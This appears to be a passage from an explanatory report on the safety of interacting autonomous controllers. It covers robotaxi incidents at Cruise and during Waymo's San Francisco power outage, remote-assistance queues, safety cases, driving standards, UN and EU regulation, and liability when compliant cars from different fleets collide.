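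Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. According to Cruise's summary, the report found that staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging but did not mention the dragging aloud, and that the evidence did not establish that they meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the report leaves out internal discussions at General Motors, Cruise's owner. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to a summary by the engineer Luu. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

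Staying stopped is not always right either. A car that stays stopped after every bump blocks the lane until a person inspects the scene, often remotely.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure that at one point affected 130,000 customers turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

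The cars had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". Cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

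To illustrate how quickly such a queue can form, suppose 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 600 cars each ask once an hour at unrelated times, about ten requests arrive per minute and nearly all get an immediate answer. More than 40 would practically never arrive in one minute by chance. But if the lights go out and all 600 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits 15 minutes, even though no car has asked more often than usual in that hour.

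Each car's request was reasonable, even careful, and the harm came from the number of cars that made it at once, unlike the earlier cases in which copies of one controller made the same error together. A monitor inside each car could not have detected this problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) demonstrates the same limit with four simulated surveillance drones that share a cap on their radio transmissions. A monitor that saw only one drone's transmissions did no better than guessing at whether the team had exceeded the cap. A central monitor failed when jamming cut off one drone, because the total looked acceptable without that drone's transmissions. A monitor for a fleet therefore also has to detect which members have gone silent.

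Besides the delays to passengers, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which, at the electricity company, had started the outage. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so crews had trouble reaching anyone who could move a car.

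Philip Koopman, who also examined Mobileye's distance formula, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair if each car is judged separately, but the cars are designed to ask for help, and that design relied on there being enough helpers. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that the episode shows remote assistance needs to be regulated. More helpers would shorten the queue, but a company that hired enough for the year's peak demand would have most of them idle the rest of the time.

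Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may also have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. During the outage, Waymo coordinated a fallback for the whole fleet. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, which avoided another rush.

Afterwards Waymo apologised and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. It also announced a fleet-wide software update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Fewer requests for confirmation should shorten queues in the next outage, but a car that crosses a dark junction without asking relies more on its own judgement that other drivers will stop and take their turn.

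## Safety cases, standards and regulation for interacting controllers

Tests, filters, proofs and monitors each support part of the claim that a controller is safe. Before a driverless car enters service, somebody has to combine these parts and check that nothing important is missing, usually by writing a safety case. A safety case has a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", and a context, which defines where, when and among whom the claim holds. It also has an argument, which breaks the claim into smaller claims that people can check, and evidence, which consists of the test results, proofs and records that support those smaller claims.

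Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, but some were done poorly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A safety case is therefore most useful when someone independent tries to refute it.

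### A short safety case for the narrow street

Suppose a company is writing a safety case to show that its car can safely meet other companies' robotaxis in the narrow street. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Statement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The car drives at up to 30 km/h on mapped residential streets in one city, where two other companies run robotaxis | Maps, traffic counts, tests of the speed limiter |
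| Main claim | At most 2 in a million meetings with these robotaxis end in a collision | The three statements below |
| Claim A | At most 0.5 in a million meetings end in a collision in which the other car stays below 30 km/h and does not accelerate once this car has entered the gap | A proof for the safety filter, accelerated simulation, brake and sensor tests |
| **Partner assumption** | The other companies' cars break these limits in at most 10 in a million meetings | Recorded meetings, joint simulation, written commitments from the other companies |
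| Claim B | When the other car breaks the limits, this car still avoids a collision at least nine times in ten | Tests with adversarial partners and injected faults |

The argument adds up the two ways in which a collision can happen, per million meetings:

$$0.5 + 10 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1.5$$

This is below 2, so the main claim holds. If one of the other companies updates its software and the robotaxis then break the limits in 40 meetings per million instead of 10, the total rises to 4.5. The main claim is then false, although the company that made the claim has changed nothing.

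The partner assumption is also the hardest statement to support with records. It takes about 300,000 meetings in which no robotaxi breaks the limits, by the earlier rule for clean meetings. A fleet of 250 cars, each with 20 meetings a day, would need over 16 years to record that many if 1 percent of its meetings were with other companies' robotaxis. It would need 200 days if those robotaxis made up 30 percent of traffic. The evidence therefore accumulates quickly only once the company is exposed to the risk, and every update by the other companies makes the older records less relevant.

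Claim B looks easier to support. 29 staged violations without a collision would be enough for 95 percent confidence, provided they resemble the violations that other companies' cars commit.

### What the standards require

Several standards and methods can guide such an argument. Under most of them, developers should consider other road users but can decide for themselves what those road users might do.

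ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Its aim is "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies" (quoted in Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024, *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*). The Cruise car that hit the bus is an example, because its sensors and brakes worked but its prediction was wrong. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such errors, including the behaviour of other road users, and reduce the number of hazardous situations they do not yet know about. That number can rise again when another company's robotaxis arrive in a city.

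UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products and lists many topics it must address, including interaction with people and other road users, but sets no pass mark. Its most useful requirement for checking assumptions about partners is a set of safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds after launch. In the example, one indicator would be how often other robotaxis break the limits. IEEE 2846, covered earlier, lists the kinds of limit a developer must state.

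ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety requirements, data, testing and in-use monitoring of AI components in road vehicles. A controller trained by self-play learns by interacting with copies of itself, so those copies are in effect part of its training data. A developer who follows the document should therefore have to explain why the copies are representative of the traffic the controller will meet.

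AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives a template argument for each of six steps: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers, and a 2025 extension, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to reinforcement learning. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole vehicle. If those requirements overlook other companies' cars, an engineer can complete every step correctly and still produce a safety argument that omits them.

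AERoS adapts the same six steps to robot swarms. It concerns emergent behaviour, which results from the robots' interaction and isn't described in any single robot's program. Its safety requirements therefore apply to the swarm as well as to each robot. Its main example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. AERoS comes closest to what is needed for a mixed street, but it is harder to apply there because no company can change the rules of every robot, as one team can in the cloakroom.

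Aviation guidance is stricter about process but narrower in scope. The 2024 guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE limited the first version of its process standard to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The ACAS Xu networks would fit this description because they were trained on a finished table, but a policy trained in millions of simulated dogfights would not. Aviation also has a separate standard for how different collision avoidance systems must coordinate, while driving has no equivalent that all robotaxi companies must follow.

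### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and accepts other members' approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries can write into their own law, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

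Regulation No. 185 is not in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it is adopted only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. The template has no direct force either. Each country has to start its own process and may decline with reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into federal rules. China has announced more detailed national rules.

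Both versions rely more on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The draft that Sidley reviewed states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical threshold. Manufacturers must also describe the conditions the car is meant to operate in, including other road users and the traffic context. An assumption about how partners behave would belong in that description, but the manufacturer writes the description itself.

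Negotiators are still discussing who counts as a partner. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and asked whether a car should have to respond to insects. They postponed a decision on the proposal.

The rules also restrict unreasonable disruption to traffic. A proposed revision of the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that a car may join a motorway or wait at a turn even if others have to adjust their speed. A standoff in which two robotaxis wait for each other is harder to classify, because each car's waiting would be normal if the other moved.

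Learned controllers get no separate treatment. Japan collected views from governments and industry on end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles the whole task from sensing to steering. The common view was that Regulation No. 185 generally suits these systems and that they should not be a special case. GlobalAutoRegs also records agreement that investigators must be able to find the root cause of a failure, which is difficult if the cause is a convention spread across a network's weights.

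### European type approval and the AI Act

The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, requires protection against foreseeable errors by other road users and covers critical situations that include miscommunication. It compares the automated vehicle's overall risk with that of a human-driven vehicle in similar situations.

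The 2022 text lists conditions that a car must recognise as limits on its operation, including rain, fog, light, road markings, road type and area. Traffic mix is not on the list, although a manufacturer could add it. A car may therefore be within its approved conditions while surrounded by robotaxis that its manufacturer never tested it with. The Commission also left out a common data format for convoys that mix brands, because work on a standard was still under way.

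The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed them. How these duties apply depends on the machine.

| Controller | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply | High-risk duties apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Machinery, such as many warehouse robots | Matching duties to be added to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
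| Cars and civil aircraft | Most duties do not apply directly; sector rules have to take them into account | Depends on the sector rules |
| Military aircraft | Excluded | None |

The Act thus has little direct effect on robotaxis. It matters more for traffic-signal and voltage controllers, which researchers have so far tested mainly in simulation. Even among these, a signal controller trained only to shorten queues might not count as a safety component, because the amended definition depends on whether the system is meant to prevent harm or whether its failure would endanger people or property.

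Where the duties do apply, they explicitly cover interaction with other AI systems. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines foreseeable misuse to include use that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Developers must assess the risks of such misuse. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires them, where relevant, to analyse interaction with other AI systems after launch. But each developer carries out these checks for its own product.

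### Nobody certifies the mixture

If every company proves its own claim, the street may still be unsafe. Let $F_i$ be the requirement that agent $i$ has to meet, and $F^*$ what people want from all the agents together. Altmann and colleagues study the case in which

$$F_1(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F_N(\pi_N) \;\text{ is true, but }\; F^*(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N) \;\text{ is false}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The gap arises because designers have to split the overall aim into one requirement per agent, and the pieces seldom capture all of it.

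One of their two small simulations resembles the narrow street. Two agents have to pass through the same bottleneck in opposite directions, and each gains 50 points for reaching its target and loses 1 per step. The researchers trained the agents separately, as different vendors would, and then ran them together. In both simulations, combining the agents caused marked drops in performance and failures that could be dangerous in a real system, whether the agents had learned their behaviour or used a planner. Trouble at the bottleneck is unsurprising because the agents observed only their own position and their nearest target. A real car can detect the other car but not which convention it follows.

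*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines who can address such failures. It distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. From each setting to the next, more of the available controls lie outside the organisation that deploys the agent.

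The report concerns agents built on language models, such as those that process claims or negotiate purchases. It says the framework may extend to reinforcement learning but does not claim that it does. The three settings do fit the machines discussed here. Three Waymos on a dead-end street belong to one organisation, which can change all of them. The Air Force's combat aircraft come from several companies, but one customer sets the common architecture and could require joint tests. The robotaxi companies in Austin share little beyond traffic law, which settles many encounters but was written for human drivers, who can wave each other through.

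### Protocols, joint tests and shared reports

The most direct remedy is to let the cars communicate. An SAE classification distinguishes four levels of cooperation between vehicles: sharing their current state, sharing their intentions, seeking agreement, and following instructions. In the narrow street, sharing positions adds little to what the cameras detect. Sharing intentions helps more, but if both cars signal that they will wait, they are still stuck and need a rule to break the tie. In TCAS, if the units on two aircraft select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number changes its advice. This arbitrary rule works because every unit contains it.

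Companies could also test their controllers against each other before their cars meet on the road. A neutral laboratory could run each company's software in sealed form, so that nobody has to reveal it. If five companies each release an update every month and test it with the other four, the laboratory has to run 240 pairings a year, each with perhaps millions of simulated meetings. That much computing is feasible, but it is harder to agree on a simulator in which every company's sensors and software work properly. Testing in pairs would also miss encounters like the first Austin standoff, which involved three companies' cars.

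Shared incident reports would reveal what the simulator missed. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew this requirement for three years in a lighter form focused on safety-critical information. Crash reports do not capture a standoff that ends without contact, though such a standoff might be the earliest sign that two conventions clash. The UN rules, as written, go further and require manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences. However, to detect a clash, someone must also match the reports from both companies.

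### The case against mandatory coordination

A shared protocol can spread a mistake to every system that uses it. Systems with different designs will sometimes conflict, but they are less likely to all fail at the same time. The TCAS flaw involved in the Überlingen collision was in the standard, so buying from another manufacturer would not have avoided it. The corrected standard appeared six years after the collision, and European rules gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to adopt it. Waymo, which needed nobody else's agreement, corrected its prediction of towed vehicles across its fleet within weeks.

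Attackers can also exploit messages. A digital signature can prove that a message came from a registered car, but not that its content is true. A hacked car could send a validly signed message saying it will yield, but then drive on. A car that relied on the message would be worse off than one that had only tracked the other car's movement.

Communication equipment adds cost before it brings most of its benefit. If a share $s$ of cars have the equipment, only about $s^2$ of meetings are between two equipped cars. When 10 percent of cars have it, that is 1 percent of meetings, and at 70 percent it is still less than half. American regulators proposed mandatory messages between new cars in 2017 and withdrew the proposal in 2023. Suppliers are also concerned about the cost of keeping records. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns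 that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

These objections are strong against a protocol that controls how cars drive, but much weaker against a tie-break rule for cars that have stopped or are moving at walking pace. Under such a rule, each car would keep its own safety filter and treat a message as a request, so a false message would cause a delay or, at worst, a dented bumper. Robotaxi companies could also adopt such a rule among themselves without waiting for other cars to carry the equipment.

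### When two compliant controllers fail together

Suppose cars from the two fleets, which have different give-way rules, meet on a street where both rules require them to go, and they collide. Each company has a valid approval and a safety case that an assessor accepted.

An injured passenger may not have to work out how responsibility divides between the companies involved. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several companies liable for the same damage. But the victim generally still has to show that a product was defective, and each company can point out that its car behaves properly with every partner that follows the same rule.

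Finding the cause is no easier, because both cars contributed. The collision would not have happened if either had waited. Proposed guidance on the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a root-cause analysis of collisions during a manufacturer's testing, and evidence of a remedy if the system played a part. After launch, monitoring duties and national law apply instead. The records may not show which car moved first, because the 2022 European rules require event times to be accurate only to within one second. Two cars' records could therefore be out by two seconds relative to each other, and cars driving towards each other at 30 km/h each close 33 metres in that time. Many systems will record times more accurately than the rules require, but investigators can't rely on that.

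*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) contrasts blaming an individual for human error with changing the system around that individual. It recommends the second approach for generative AI agents, and the approach suits this collision too. After Überlingen, investigators could direct recommendations to the bodies responsible for the TCAS standard and for the rules on obeying TCAS. No comparable body is responsible for how cars from two robotaxi companies settle which goes first.

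Without one, even careful repairs can go wrong. If both companies study the collision and each changes its software so that its cars wait for the other's, the cars will stop colliding on that street but will block it.
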